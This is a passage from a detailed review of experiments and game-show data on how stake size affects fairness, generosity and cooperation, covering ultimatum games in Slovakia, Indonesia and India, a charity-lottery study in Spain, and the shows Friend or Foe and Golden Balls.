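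|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crowns (2.5 hours' wages) | 45.1% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| 300 crowns (12.5 hours) | 46.0% | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| 1,500 crowns (62.5 hours) | 42.3% | 8.8% | 13.6% |

The average offers exclude a few proposers who repeatedly offered more than half and one who offered almost nothing in every game. The differences in first-game offers were not statistically significant.

The first game alone showed no sign that stakes affected rejections. Responders rejected 3 of 14 unequal offers at the smallest stake, 1 of 20 at the middle one and 4 of 15 at the largest. Slonim and Roth then simulated 500 experiments in which stakes had the same effect as in their full data. Analyzing only the first game detected this effect in fewer than 5% of the simulations, while analyzing all ten games always detected the difference between the smallest and largest stakes. Earlier experiments had used similar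 numbers of people and usually only one game, so their failure to find an effect on rejections is almost no evidence against one. The Cape Town public goods experiment also had limited ability to detect an effect, though the problem was less severe.

For a proposer, the change in rejections was important. The statistical model that Slonim and Roth fitted to their results predicts that responders would reject an offer of 25% about 78% of the time at the smallest stake but only 33% of the time at the largest. Combining these rates with the proposer's share gives the average return from a greedy offer and a nearly equal one:

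| Offer to the responder | Proposer's average return, smallest stake | Proposer's average return, largest stake |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% of the pot | 50% of the pot |
| 45% | 50% of the pot | 54% of the pot |

Low offers therefore cost proposers a lot when the pot was small and almost nothing when it was large. Proposers seem to have learned this. Among those who started by offering at least 35%, average offers fell over the ten games at the two larger stakes but not at the smallest. When Slonim and Roth simulated this learning, proposers of every kind lowered their offers against responders who behaved like those at the larger stakes, and raised them against responders who behaved like those at the smallest.

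Even at the largest stake, three of the 22 responders who were offered 40% rejected that offer once, giving up 600 crowns, or 25 hours' wages.

### Three months' spending in Indonesia

Cameron's participants were students at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, who played twice with a different partner each time. The first pot was always 5,000 rupiah, about $2.30. The second was 5,000 for one group, 40,000 for another and 200,000 (about $93) for a third. The students did not know in advance that the pot would grow. Cameron compared the 200,000 rupiah with the students' reported monthly spending, though some later accounts describe it as three months' wages.

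| Second pot | Pairs | Average offer, first and second game | Offers accepted, first and second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 29 | 46.7%, 39.9% | 76.9%, 69.2% |
| 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 43.3%, 44.8% | 85.3%, 91.2% |
| 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 38.5%, 41.9% | 79.3%, 89.7% |

Offers did not fall when the pot grew. If anything, proposers became more careful. In the group that moved up to 200,000 rupiah, the number offering less than 20% dropped from nine to three. With a larger pot, responders are less likely to reject a low offer, but a rejection would hurt a risk-averse proposer much more. These two effects seem to have roughly canceled out in Indonesia.

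Responders did become more tolerant of low offers when the stakes rose, though the evidence is weaker than in Slovakia. Cameron estimated that responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share of the 200,000-rupiah pot than responders in the second game of the group that stayed at 5,000. This difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, and a joint test of all three groups found no significant effect. One student in the lowest spending category turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly a month's expenses.

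Another 40 pairs played the same game for imaginary money, and responders accepted only about half of the offers. People lose nothing by refusing imaginary money, so surveys about enormous sums probably exaggerate how often they would reject unfair offers. In a 1995 experiment by Straub and Murnighan, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe, people's minimum acceptable offer averaged 20% for pots of $10 to $100, 16.6% for an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5% for an imaginary $1 million. Taken literally, the last figure means refusing anything below $105,000, which presumably few people would do if the money were real.

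### Most of a year's wages in India

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) raised the stakes much further in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*. They ran the game in villages in northeast India with pots of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. A day's wage was around 100 rupees, so the largest pot was worth about 200 days' work.

Ordinary ultimatum games produce few very unfair offers, so it is hard to learn how people respond to them. Andersen and colleagues designed their experiment to encourage low offers and found that responders were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high. A blog post about the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stake, but more than a quarter at the second-highest.

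The drop makes sense, since rejecting an offer of 10% meant losing two days' wages when the pot was 2,000 rupees and 20 days' wages when it was 20,000. But with only 24 decisions, a true rejection rate as high as about 21% could produce a single rejection by chance.

The average share that proposers offered also fell at each higher stake, although the amount in rupees rose. This differs from the Indonesian result, perhaps because the stakes were larger or because proposers in India were encouraged to be greedy. The low offers in India don't show what villagers would have proposed unprompted. But if the encouragement had the same effect at every stake, it can't explain why the share fell as stakes rose.

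### Giving when nobody can refuse

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combines 31 comparisons of stakes from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants in total. It measures the effect of stake size with Cohen's d, the difference between average offers at low and high stakes divided by the standard deviation of individual offers. A positive value means people offered a larger share when the stakes were small.

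Higher stakes had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game (d = 0.02) and reduced them slightly in the dictator game (d = 0.14). If individual offers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, they would fall by 0.4 and 2.8 percentage points respectively. The analysis covered only offers, so it is compatible with the finding that responders reject offers less often at high stakes.

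As stakes rise, the share offered falls less in ultimatum games than in dictator games, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Fear of rejection could explain such a difference. With a larger pot, a proposer loses more if a low offer is rejected, while a dictator faces no rejection and saves more money by giving a smaller share. In the Slovak experiment, however, fear kept offers generous only until proposers learned how rarely responders reject offers from a large pot.

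The dictator result also comes mostly from small sums. The highest stake in the typical dictator experiment was $20, only 4.5 times the lowest. Giving tended to fall more in experiments with a wider range of stakes, and Larney and colleagues estimated the relationship as

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(ratio of highest to lowest stake)

This gives an effect of 0.44, usually called medium, for stakes 100 times larger, and 0.68 for stakes 1,000 times larger. The second figure is a loose extrapolation, because none of the 18 comparisons raised the stakes more than a hundredfold.

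Even the two comparisons with a hundredfold increase in stakes disagree. Both come from a 2015 experiment in Bangladesh by Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim, which used stakes of 100 taka (about a day's wage) and 10,000 taka. The larger stake greatly reduced dictators' generosity when they decided how much to give (d = 1.10), but had almost no effect when they decided how much to take from the other person (d = −0.10). Both versions offer the same possible divisions of the money, so the description of the choice seems to have mattered as much as the stakes. But each comparison had only 45 participants, and samples that small can easily produce extreme results.

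### Giving away a month's pay

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, ran a larger experiment with students at a Spanish university. Students could win a lottery prize of €5, €100 or €1,000, and each decided beforehand what share of it to give to charity. The largest prize was about an average month's pay for someone their age. The analysis compares the choices of different students at the three stakes.

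| Prize | Students | Average share given | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 177 | 48% | €2.40 |
| €100 | 168 | 26% | €26 |
| €1,000 | 171 | 22% | €220 |

As the prize grew 200-fold from the smallest to the largest, the average gift grew about 92-fold, so people gave more money but a smaller share of the prize. The fall in the share given has an effect size (d) of roughly 0.8, based on the variation implied by the paper's standard errors. The formula from Larney and colleagues predicts 0.5 for a 200-fold increase.

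Much of the decline came from fewer students giving away most or all of the money. Between the €5 and €1,000 stakes, the share giving away everything fell by about 30 percentage points, to 2%, and the share giving more than half fell from 37% to 4%. About 10% split the prize equally at each stake. The share giving nothing was 21% at €5, 35% at €100 and 18% at €1,000.

Giving away €5 may therefore reveal little about what a person would do with €1,000, but equal sharing seems less sensitive to the stakes. Some apparently unconditional cooperators in small-stakes experiments may likewise not care about the money. The result also weakens the idea that people respond to stakes only when they can compare several of them, as Yamagishi's participants could. Each student decided about one prize before seeing any other, and the size of that prize still made a large difference.

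The lottery makes the result harder to interpret, because Brañas-Garza and colleagues did not tell students their chances of winning. Students who assumed they were less likely to win €1,000 than €5 might have promised a larger share of the €1,000 than they would have given if they were certain to receive it, so the experiment may understate the effect of stakes. In a separate test with €5, students gave somewhat less when they were certain to receive the money. The comparison between €5 and €1,000 is cleaner than those involving €100, because the €100 version took place online during Spain's first week of lockdown and sent donations to a charity the students did not know.

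### Trusting with larger sums

In a 2005 study, Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson varied the stakes of a trust game in Bangladesh. Larney and colleagues report that senders passed on a significantly smaller share as the stakes grew, but the share receivers returned did not fall significantly.

If receivers remained as trustworthy as before, a drop in repayment cannot explain why senders trusted them less. Senders may have wrongly expected receivers to repay less, or they may have been less willing to risk a sum they could not afford to lose. In either case, cooperation that needs someone to go first might never start at high stakes, even between two people who would both repay trust.

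Steady repayment also contrasts with the Tokyo experiments, in which second movers were less likely to return cooperation as the amounts grew. A receiver in a trust game can return part of the money, while a second mover in a prisoner's dilemma has to cooperate fully or defect. Someone who becomes slightly less generous can therefore send back slightly less in a trust game but may defect altogether in a prisoner's dilemma.

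### Separating culture from money

Cultural differences can be mistaken for an effect of stakes in these games too, because people in different places play the ultimatum game differently. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that more than half of American students would accept an offer of 10%, while almost no Kenyan farmers would. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half, possibly because a large gift would have created a debt that was hard to repay. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that proposers in small-scale societies made higher offers where people had more exposure to markets.

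The experiments in Cape Town, Slovakia, Indonesia and India reduce this problem by comparing different stakes within the same country. Cameron also compared Indonesian students playing for 5,000 rupiah with Americans playing for $10, which had similar purchasing power, and found no significant difference in offers or acceptance rates.

A comparison within one country does not show that stakes would have the same effect elsewhere, because culture might influence how people respond to large sums as well as small ones. If villagers feel a strong duty to share windfalls, for example, they may keep sharing at stakes where people in another country would stop.

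Experiments that run the same game in two countries can test this, but the existing ones used small stakes. Larney and colleagues include a 2013 dictator game by Raihani, Mace and Lamba with stakes of $1, $5 and $10. Larger stakes reduced the share given in India (d = 0.32) but had no effect in the United States (d = 0.00). The difference might reflect culture, or it might arise because $10 buys more in India and is a larger part of most people's income there. Keuschnigg and colleagues addressed the second possibility in 2016 by using smaller dollar amounts in India than in the United States. Their dictator experiments still showed a slightly larger effect in India, but neither country's result was distinguishable from zero. In their ultimatum games, the estimated effect was close to zero and the same in both countries.

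The Spanish experiment found a large effect of stakes in a rich country, with a prize worth about a month's pay. Together with the Bangladeshi giving experiment, it suggests that generosity declines with large stakes in more than one culture. There is less evidence from rich countries on refusing unfair offers. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared pots of $10 and $100 in the United States in 1996 and found no significant difference in offers or rejections, but the study had only 51 pairs, and even the larger pot was worth far less than a month's income.

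Experiments in low-income settings have other limitations. Karagözoğlu and Urhan recommend measuring participants' income, financial needs and attitudes to risk, since the same sum can matter much more to one person than to another in the same village. Participants also usually receive the money as a windfall, and people give less in dictator games when they have earned it. The blog post on the Indian experiment also raises the ethical objection that Andersen's team encouraged low offers that could cost poor villagers a month's or even a year's income if the responder refused.

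The largest Indian pot was worth only $410. Using results from it to predict how a richer person would behave with $50,000 assumes that people judge a sum mainly by comparing it with their income. This is plausible, but few research budgets can cover the prizes needed to test it directly.

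## Friend or Foe: cooperation and learning between seasons

Television producers have larger budgets than researchers. On the American cable show *Friend or Foe* (2002–2003), pairs of strangers won money together by answering trivia questions, then each decided separately whether to share it or try to take it all. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues gathered data on all 105 episodes, in which 315 pairs played for an average prize of $3,314 and a largest prize of about $16,400. The contestants took home more than $700,000 in total.

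### How the show worked

Each episode began with six strangers. A producer introduced three of them to the other three, reading out good and bad points the contestants had reported about themselves. The first three then wrote down whom they wanted as a partner. If two or more wanted the same person, that person chose between them.

The pairs answered four questions worth $500 each in the first round and four worth $1,000 each in the second. In the third, the last remaining pair had 60 seconds to answer ten questions worth $500 each, and doubled its total if it got them all right. In the first season, each pair also started with $200, so a perfect score was $22,200.

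After each round, the pair with the lowest score entered a "Trust Box" to divide their winnings before leaving the show. Each player had a hidden button and pressed it to choose "foe". The payoffs were the same as on *Golden Balls*, so a lone defector took everything and two defectors got nothing.

### Cooperation at small and large prizes

About 45% of contestants chose "friend". The introductions to two early drafts of the research give the figure as 55%, but the tables in both drafts show that 55% chose "foe". With the labels corrected, the cooperation rate was 45% for prizes below $3,000, 46% for prizes above $3,000 and 45% for prizes above $5,000.

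The only hint of an effect was at the smallest prize, $200, where 61% of the 36 contestants cooperated, but the difference from other prizes could be due to chance. Across all prizes, the estimated effect of prize size on cooperation was almost exactly zero. The margin of error in the earlier of the two drafts, *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003), implies that making the prize ten times larger could have changed cooperation by up to about 9 percentage points in either direction. So cooperation clearly didn't collapse as prizes grew from hundreds of dollars to thousands, but it might have declined slightly.

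In *Friend or Foe? A Natural Experiment of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, List (2006) analyzed 117 games from the first season and also found that prize size had a negligible effect. The two findings aren't independent, because the other team's data include the same season. List found that 50% of contestants cooperated, compared with about a third in typical one-shot laboratory games. Many things could explain the difference. The contestants had met, had earned the money together and were on television, and the host told them in every episode that they would "share as friends or fight over as foes".

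List also found that partners who had chosen each other were more cooperative. When a contestant whom several people wanted picked one of them, both partners were 23 percentage points more likely to cooperate than in pairs that were nobody's first choice. Laboratory experimenters usually assign partners at random, so they miss this effect. Choosing may not itself cause the cooperation, since people who are good at looking trustworthy, or at recognizing trustworthy people, might also be more likely to end up in these pairs.

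### Prizes that players earned themselves

Pairs on *Friend or Foe* earned large prizes by answering many questions correctly, whereas a controlled experiment would assign the stakes at random. Pairs with large prizes therefore differed from pairs with small ones in more than the money. They were better at trivia and had usually spent longer together, and those that survived the first round had seen other pairs make their final decisions.

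Any of these differences could hide an effect of the stakes. Partners who have just won $8,000 together may like each other more than partners who got every question wrong, and that goodwill could offset the greater temptation and leave the cooperation rate unchanged. The bias could also go the other way, if successful contestants feel more entitled to the money.

Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing pairs that left in the same round. These pairs had spent about the same time on the show and seen the same number of decisions, and the size of the prize still made no clear difference. But first-round losers played for at most $1,700, so this comparison provides little evidence about the largest prizes.

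They also recorded which partner had first suggested each answer. In the first season, the partner who had contributed more was more likely to defect, by about 5 percentage points for each additional correct answer. This might reflect gratitude in the weaker player or a sense of entitlement in the stronger one. The pattern disappeared in the second season.

Unequal contributions may also explain an unusual pattern among first-round losers. Defection was low among pairs with no correct answers, high among those with one, lower with two and higher again with three. With one or three correct answers, one partner must have contributed more, whereas with two they could have contributed equally.

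The size of the prize still had little effect after accounting for each partner's answers. However, this adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the prize from that of the success that produced it, because the number of correct answers largely determines both. List didn't try to measure each partner's contribution, since partners had to agree on each answer and the broadcasts included only parts of their discussions.

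A prize that depends mostly on luck would be a better test. Chance played a much larger part in setting the jackpot on *Golden Balls*, where van den Assem and colleagues did find less cooperation as small prizes grew.

### Is guilt worth more than $1,350?

The median prize among cooperators was about $2,700. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues infer that contestants who cooperated for that amount would have felt guilt or shame worth more than $1,350 if they had defected on a cooperator. Guilt and shame seem to have mattered, since contestants who chose "foe" often apologized on air, and some explained that they needed the money or had expected their partner to defect.

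But the researchers apply the $1,350 figure to nearly half of the 630 contestants, when the evidence supports it for only about 22%. Although 45% chose "friend", only half of those played for $2,700 or more. The other cooperators may have felt just as guilty about defecting, but their choices don't prove it because they gave up less money.

The inference also depends on the assumption that nobody likes cooperating when the other player defects. Some people might like it on television, because it makes them look generous.

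Suppose a contestant feels no guilt, but thinks that choosing "friend" on air is worth V dollars whatever the partner does. If the partner defects with probability p and the prize is x, choosing "friend" is better when

V > (1 − p)·x/2

With a $2,700 prize and the actual defection rate of 55%, V needs to be only about $608. For a contestant who sees a 90% chance of defection, it needs to be only $135. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues reasonably argue that contestants were unlikely to be certain of defection when almost half of players cooperated, but even without that certainty, cooperation could cost them much less than $1,350 on average.

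Some contestants may place a high value on their reputation. List suggests thinking of the show as one round of a longer game with the audience, in which defecting might cost a player money later. Only 0.6% of cable households watched, according to figures that Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues cite, so few contestants would have had acquaintances who happened to see it. But many presumably told friends and family to watch. The $1,350 may therefore include the value of avoiding their disapproval, which an anonymous player wouldn't face.

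The $1,350 figure for the value of a clear conscience also varies with the prize. The same method gives a minimum of $100 for people who cooperated for $200 and $2,500 for people who cooperated for $5,000. The cooperation rate stayed roughly constant as the prize grew, whereas fixed guilt would have made it fall, so Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues infer that guilt and similar concerns grow roughly in proportion to the money. This inference is reasonable, provided that the way contestants earned their prizes didn't hide a decline in cooperation.

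### Two groups with different information

The producers taped all 40 episodes of the first season before the show premiered on June 3, 2002, so none of those contestants could have watched it. The network then aired the episodes twice a day on weekdays and repeated them on weekends. It taped another 65 episodes in late summer, and those contestants could have seen 120 games before playing.

This created a natural experiment on what happens when people learn how others behave. Nobody played twice, so contestants could learn only from watching strangers. Viewers could easily see that about half of players defected, and careful viewers could also learn which kinds of people defected more often.

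Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues use a simple example to explain why such knowledge could reduce cooperation. Suppose half of all players are conditional cooperators, who choose "friend" if they think the chance of defection is no more than 50%. The other half care only about money and always choose "foe".

If players know nothing about their partners, every conditional cooperator expects a 50% chance of defection and chooses "friend". In one quarter of the games, two cooperators meet and share the prize. In half, a cooperator meets a money-seeker, who takes everything. In the remaining quarter, two money-seekers meet and get nothing.

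Now suppose all players can tell what type their partner is. Two conditional cooperators still share the prize, but a cooperator who meets a money-seeker now chooses "foe" too. Mutual defection therefore rises from one quarter of games to three quarters, even though nobody has become greedier. Mutual cooperation stays at one quarter, and no game ends with one player exploiting the other.

Only the money-seekers lose, as their average winnings fall from half of the prize to zero. A conditional cooperator wins an average of a quarter of the prize in both cases, because the only games that change are those in which the cooperator would have got nothing anyway. Cooperators can therefore use the information to punish money-seekers without losing any money themselves.

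More generally, if a share p of players would defect without information, pairs win 1 − p² of the available money. With perfect information they win only (1 − p)². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the share of games in which one player would have taken everything from the other.

The example assumes that two conditional cooperators who recognize each other will both choose "friend". They could also both choose "foe" if each feared that the other would, and then they too would win nothing.

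### How play changed

Second-season contestants had far from perfect information, but they could see their partner's sex, race and approximate age. In the first season, 54% of women cooperated, compared with 47% of men. The rate was 52% for white contestants and 42% for Black contestants. The gap was largest by age, as 61% of contestants over 27 cooperated, compared with 35% of younger ones.

A partner's traits had no detectable effect on cooperation in the first season. List found the same and suggested that contestants might avoid discriminating in front of a television audience. Second-season contestants also had an audience, but some of them cooperated much more with some kinds of partner than with others. The table gives the share of the first-named group who cooperated.

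| Contestant and partner | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Women with women | 56% | 55% |
| Women with men | 52% | 34% |
| Older with older | 60% | 45% |
| Older with younger | 62% | 38% |
| White with white | 49% | 47% |
| White with Black | 54% | 25% |

Women had cooperated more than men in the first season, and older contestants more than younger ones. Women then became warier of male partners, and older contestants became warier of younger partners. Men did not adjust their play to their partner's sex, and younger contestants did not adjust theirs to their partner's age. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues point out that conditional cooperation predicts this difference, because people who defect against everyone have no use for information about their partner.

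The evidence for each trait is weak on its own. Cooperation with the less cooperative group fell further in all three cases, but the extra drop was only marginally significant for sex and race, and not significant for age. A combined test gives stronger evidence that in the second season, being in a pair of two women, two older people or two white people helped predict contestants' choices. A result this strong would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The same test found no significant effect in the first season.

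Partners' choices also matched more often in the second season. In the first season, 51% of games ended with one player cooperating and the other defecting, which is what random pairing would produce. In the second, this fell to 43%, while mutual defection rose from 24% to 36% and mutual cooperation fell from 25% to 21%. The higher defection rate alone would have reduced split results only to about 49%. The remaining 6-point drop came from partners making the same choice more often than random pairing would produce, but with about 200 games in the second season, it could be chance.

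### Who lost money

Average winnings fell from $1,463 per contestant to $926. About half of this drop came from smaller prizes, since the producers seem to have made the questions harder. The other half came from more frequent mutual defection.

The next table shows each group's average winnings as a percentage of the average prize it played for. If every pair had shared equally, each figure would be 50%.

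| Group | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 36% |
| Older contestants | 36% | 31% |
| White contestants | 35% | 33% |
| Men | 43% | 26% |
| Younger contestants | 45% | 30% |
| Black contestants | 52% | 13% |

In the first season, the groups that defected more often were more successful because they often took everything from a cooperating partner. They lost this advantage when more of their partners started defecting. Men's winnings fell from 41% to 35% of the prize when they played with other men, but from 44% to 17% when they played with women. The three more cooperative groups did about as well as before, as the example predicts for conditional cooperators. In their published 2010 article, Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues again conclude that contestants who looked less cooperative earned less because opponents avoided cooperating with them.

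Individuals suffered for their group's reputation, whatever they intended to do themselves. Black contestants almost always had a white partner, so those who defected may have done so because they expected their partner to defect. That expectation would have been correct in the second season, when 75% of white contestants defected against Black partners.

Pairs of women kept more of their prizes than any other kind of pair in the second season. Both women cooperated in 35% of these games, up from 27% in the first season, and Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues call these pairs an "island of cooperation". But there were only 26 such pairs in the first season and 40 in the second, so the increase could easily be chance.

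### Was it really learning?

If contestants had learned from the first season, they should have learned most about age. The gap in cooperation between older and younger players was 26 percentage points, while the gaps by sex and race were under 10 points and could easily have been chance. List calculates that each additional year of a partner's age was worth nearly $100 to someone planning to defect, because older partners cooperated more. Yet first-season contestants tended to prefer younger partners.

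The evidence of learning is weakest for age. In the second season, older contestants defected much more on younger partners, but also somewhat more on each other. White contestants reacted much more strongly to race, although the first season gave them little reason to. One possible explanation is that watching people lose everything on the show taught contestants to be more suspicious in general, while existing stereotypes determined whom they suspected most.

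The second-season contestants were also younger, with the share aged 27 or under rising from 40% to 55%. If people of each age had behaved as they did in the first season, this change alone would have raised the defection rate from 49% to 53%. It rose to 58% instead, so the younger cast could account for roughly 4 of the 9 percentage points. Other differences between the casts may have mattered, since some second-season contestants may have applied because they had seen the show and liked the idea of winning by defecting. The researchers had no record of which contestants had watched earlier episodes, so they couldn't compare viewers with non-viewers.

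## Golden Balls: split or steal for up to £100,150

The British show *Golden Balls*, which ran on ITV from June 2007 to December 2009, ended with the same choice as *Friend or Foe*. The sums were much larger, and chance mostly determined the jackpot. Van den Assem and colleagues obtained recordings of all but one of the 288 episodes and analyzed the decisions of the 574 finalists.

### How the show built a jackpot

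Each episode began with four strangers and a lottery machine that held 100 golden balls, each containing between £10 and £75,000. The machine released 12 at random. The producers added four "killer" balls, which contained no money and could wipe out most of the jackpot later. Each contestant received four of the 16 balls. Everyone could see inside two of each contestant's balls, but only that contestant could see inside the other two.

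The contestants then announced what was in their hidden balls, but could lie. After an open discussion, each voted secretly to remove one of the others. The person with the most votes left with nothing, and that person's balls left the game too. The group shared an interest in removing whoever held the worst balls, so anyone with a killer ball had a good reason to hide it. After the vote they all opened their hidden balls, and everyone learned who had lied.

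The three remaining contestants played the second round with 15 balls: the 12 still in the game, two new cash balls and one more killer ball. They made their announcements, argued and voted again. The two finalists took their ten balls into the third round, where the producers added another killer ball.

The finalists picked five of these 11 balls at random, one at a time. A cash ball added its value to the jackpot. A killer ball divided the jackpot so far by ten, but did not affect the value of any ball that came after it. The same five balls could therefore produce very different jackpots:

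| Order of the five balls | Jackpot |
|---|---|
| Killer, killer, £50,000, £1,000, £25,000 | £76,000 |
| £50,000, £1,000, killer, killer, £25,000 | £25,510 |
| £50,000, £1,000, £25,000, killer, killer | £760 |

Before the draw, the host always stressed the highest jackpot the pair could win, the sum of the five largest cash balls. After the draw, the finalists talked briefly and could ask about each other's intentions and make non-binding promises. This conversation lasted about 20 seconds, according to *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025). Each finalist then secretly chose "split", to share the jackpot, or "steal", to try to take all of it.

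### Why a random jackpot is better evidence

On *Friend or Foe*, better teams played for larger prizes, which could hide an effect of the stakes. Luck also affected the prize on *Golden Balls*, where a pair could play without a mistake and still end up with only £760.

Contestants had some influence through their votes. The average cash ball in the third round was worth £6,775, compared with £5,654 for all the cash balls that the machine had released. The third round also had 3.14 killer balls on average, compared with the 3.67 that random voting would have left. But after the final draw, the actual jackpot was only weakly related to the highest possible one. The correlation between them was 0.30 (with both on a logarithmic scale), so the highest possible jackpot accounts for about 9% of the variation in the actual one.

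The influence that remained probably distorted the results little, because van den Assem and colleagues found that lying in the earlier rounds did not predict whether a contestant would split. Contestants who survived by hiding a killer ball made a small jackpot more likely. If they had also been more likely to steal, they would have lowered cooperation at small jackpots and hidden some of the effect of the stakes.

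However, even when a random draw sets the jackpot, its size is still tied to the experience of winning or losing money. Many finalists with a small jackpot had just lost tens of thousands of pounds to a killer ball. That shared bad luck might make them kinder to each other, regardless of what the remaining money is worth to them.

### What the finalists played for

The average jackpot was £13,416, or about $23,500 at the exchange rate of the time. A few very large jackpots pulled up the average, and the median was £4,300. Jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150 (about $175,000), the largest of which a trainee accountant stole from a collection agent in March 2008.

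Median earnings in Britain were £397 a week in 2009, so the median jackpot was worth almost 11 weeks' pay. For 21% of contestants, the jackpot was larger than a median annual salary, and if the other player split, they would have gained more than six months' pay by stealing instead of splitting. Few experiments in low-income countries have had stakes close to this large relative to earnings, and none of the public goods experiments has.

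Overall, 52.8% of contestants chose to split. The table compares the outcomes with those that random pairing would produce at the same overall rate.

| Outcome | Actual shows | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Both split | 31% | 28% |
| One split, one stole | 44% | 50% |
| Both stole | 25% | 22% |

Partners made the same choice slightly more often than random pairing would predict. Both partners faced the same jackpot, and contestants split more often when it was small. A rough calculation suggests that the shared jackpot explains about a quarter of the difference, and the rest is small enough to be chance. The matching choices therefore do not show that partners were responding to each other.

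Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, analyzed 143 episodes from the first three series. Exactly half of the contestants chose to split, and partners' choices matched no more often than by chance.

Stealers won a larger share of the jackpot on average than splitters. About 59% of splitters faced another splitter and received half of the jackpot, so splitters won 29% of it on average. About 46% of stealers faced a splitter and took everything, so stealers won 46% on average. The finalists went home with £4,851 on average, but the median was £39 because 47% of them got nothing.

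### Cooperation falls, then levels off

Contestants who played for £500 or less split 73.4% of the time. The rate fell to about 45% as the jackpot grew and stayed near that level for the largest sums. Van den Assem and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the rate was essentially flat above £1,500.

Darai and Grätz (2010), in *Determinants of Successful Cooperation in a Face-to-Face Social Dilemma*, also report that players were more likely to cooperate successfully when the stakes were lower. An earlier version of their paper, *Golden balls*, gives an overall cooperation rate of 55%. All three teams used episodes of the same show, so their analyses are not separate tests, but they suggest that the decline does not depend on one team's methods.

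The estimates of van den Assem's team and of Burton-Chellew and West both imply that, if a single trend is fitted to all jackpots, cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the jackpot. But that trend is misleading if most of the fall took place below £1,500, because it predicts a further drop of about 18 points between £1,500 and £100,000, which the larger study did not detect.

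The evidence for the plateau is weaker at the highest stakes. In the counts published by van den Assem and colleagues, 406 contestants played for more than £1,500, but only 38 of them, in 19 shows, played for more than £50,000. With so few, a measured cooperation rate of 45% would be compatible with a true rate of 30% or 60%. Even with all 406, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in stakes. The results rule out a collapse in cooperation between £1,500 and £100,000, but not a slow decline, and they are a poor basis for estimating cooperation when billions are at stake.

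The simplest theories do not fit this pattern. Fixed guilt predicts that cooperation keeps falling as stakes rise, while linear inequity aversion predicts no fall. If each extra pound matters less than the last, cooperation could level off, but only at higher stakes than it did here. For someone with £30,000 whose satisfaction follows the logarithm of wealth, the temptation to steal from a splitter is more than 15 times as strong with a £50,000 jackpot as with a £1,500 one.

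A mixture of people fits the data better. Perhaps 45% of contestants would have split any jackpot, a little over a quarter would have stolen even for a few hundred pounds, and the other 28% would have split only if the jackpot seemed small. But each contestant made only one such decision, so the data cannot confirm that these are different types of people.

If the other player had a 45% chance of splitting, a player who split a £50,000 jackpot gave up £11,250 on average. Some players who split large jackpots may not have been making a sacrifice, because they expected the other player to steal anyway. But unless many of them were very pessimistic about their partners, some must have been willing to give up thousands of pounds.

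### Big peanuts

A few hundred pounds is a large stake by laboratory standards, and people in experiments often defect for much less. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that such sums, which they call "big peanuts", seemed very small on *Golden Balls* because contestants had hoped for tens of thousands. In their account, some contestants prefer to look nice on national television when the money seems trivial, but will accept looking greedy for what they consider a serious amount.

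The fall in cooperation alone does not prove this, because a fixed amount of embarrassment or guilt would produce a fall too. The contrast explanation also predicts that players will cooperate more over a given jackpot when they could have won more.

The researchers tested this with the highest possible jackpot, which ranged from £5,000 to £168,100. Two pairs might each end up playing for £500, though one could have won £40,000 and the other £80,000. Contestants who consider only the money at stake should behave the same way in either pair. If people judge £500 by comparison with what they might have won, the second pair should cooperate more.

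Across all episodes, contestants split more often when the highest possible jackpot was larger, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The researchers then reasoned that people who had watched the show on television would know what a normal jackpot was and rely less on the figure the host announced. They therefore allowed the effect to change with the number of episodes that had aired before each recording.

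For contestants who played before any episode had aired, doubling the highest possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points. The effect shrank as more of the show aired, at a rate that would eliminate it after about 170 episodes. When the researchers divided the show into two halves, the same doubling raised cooperation by almost 10 points in the first half and had no significant effect in the second.

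This is fairly good evidence for the contrast explanation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers seem to have thought of the role of experience after seeing the weak result for the whole sample, and a pattern found this way is more likely to be a coincidence than one they predicted. Second, Burton-Chellew and West point out that the producers recorded each series in full before broadcasting it. The number of episodes that contestants could have watched therefore rose only between series, so any other difference between the series could look like an effect of experience.

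Burton-Chellew and West used a different statistical method and found the same contrast effect in the first three series. They had submitted their results before learning of the other study. Their estimates imply that, for a typical actual jackpot, doubling the highest possible jackpot would reduce stealing from about 50% to 40%. The effect was stronger when the actual jackpot was small, as the peanuts explanation predicts.

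Goodwill between the finalists is another possible explanation. Pairs with a high possible jackpot had partly earned it by voting to keep the best balls, and this success might have made them like each other more. But goodwill should have had the same effect in later series, when the size of the possible jackpot no longer seemed to matter.

Although the effect disappeared, contestants may still have compared their jackpot with those they had seen on television, instead of with the maximum in their own episode. Yamagishi's participants in Tokyo also responded to how a stake compared with others they had seen.

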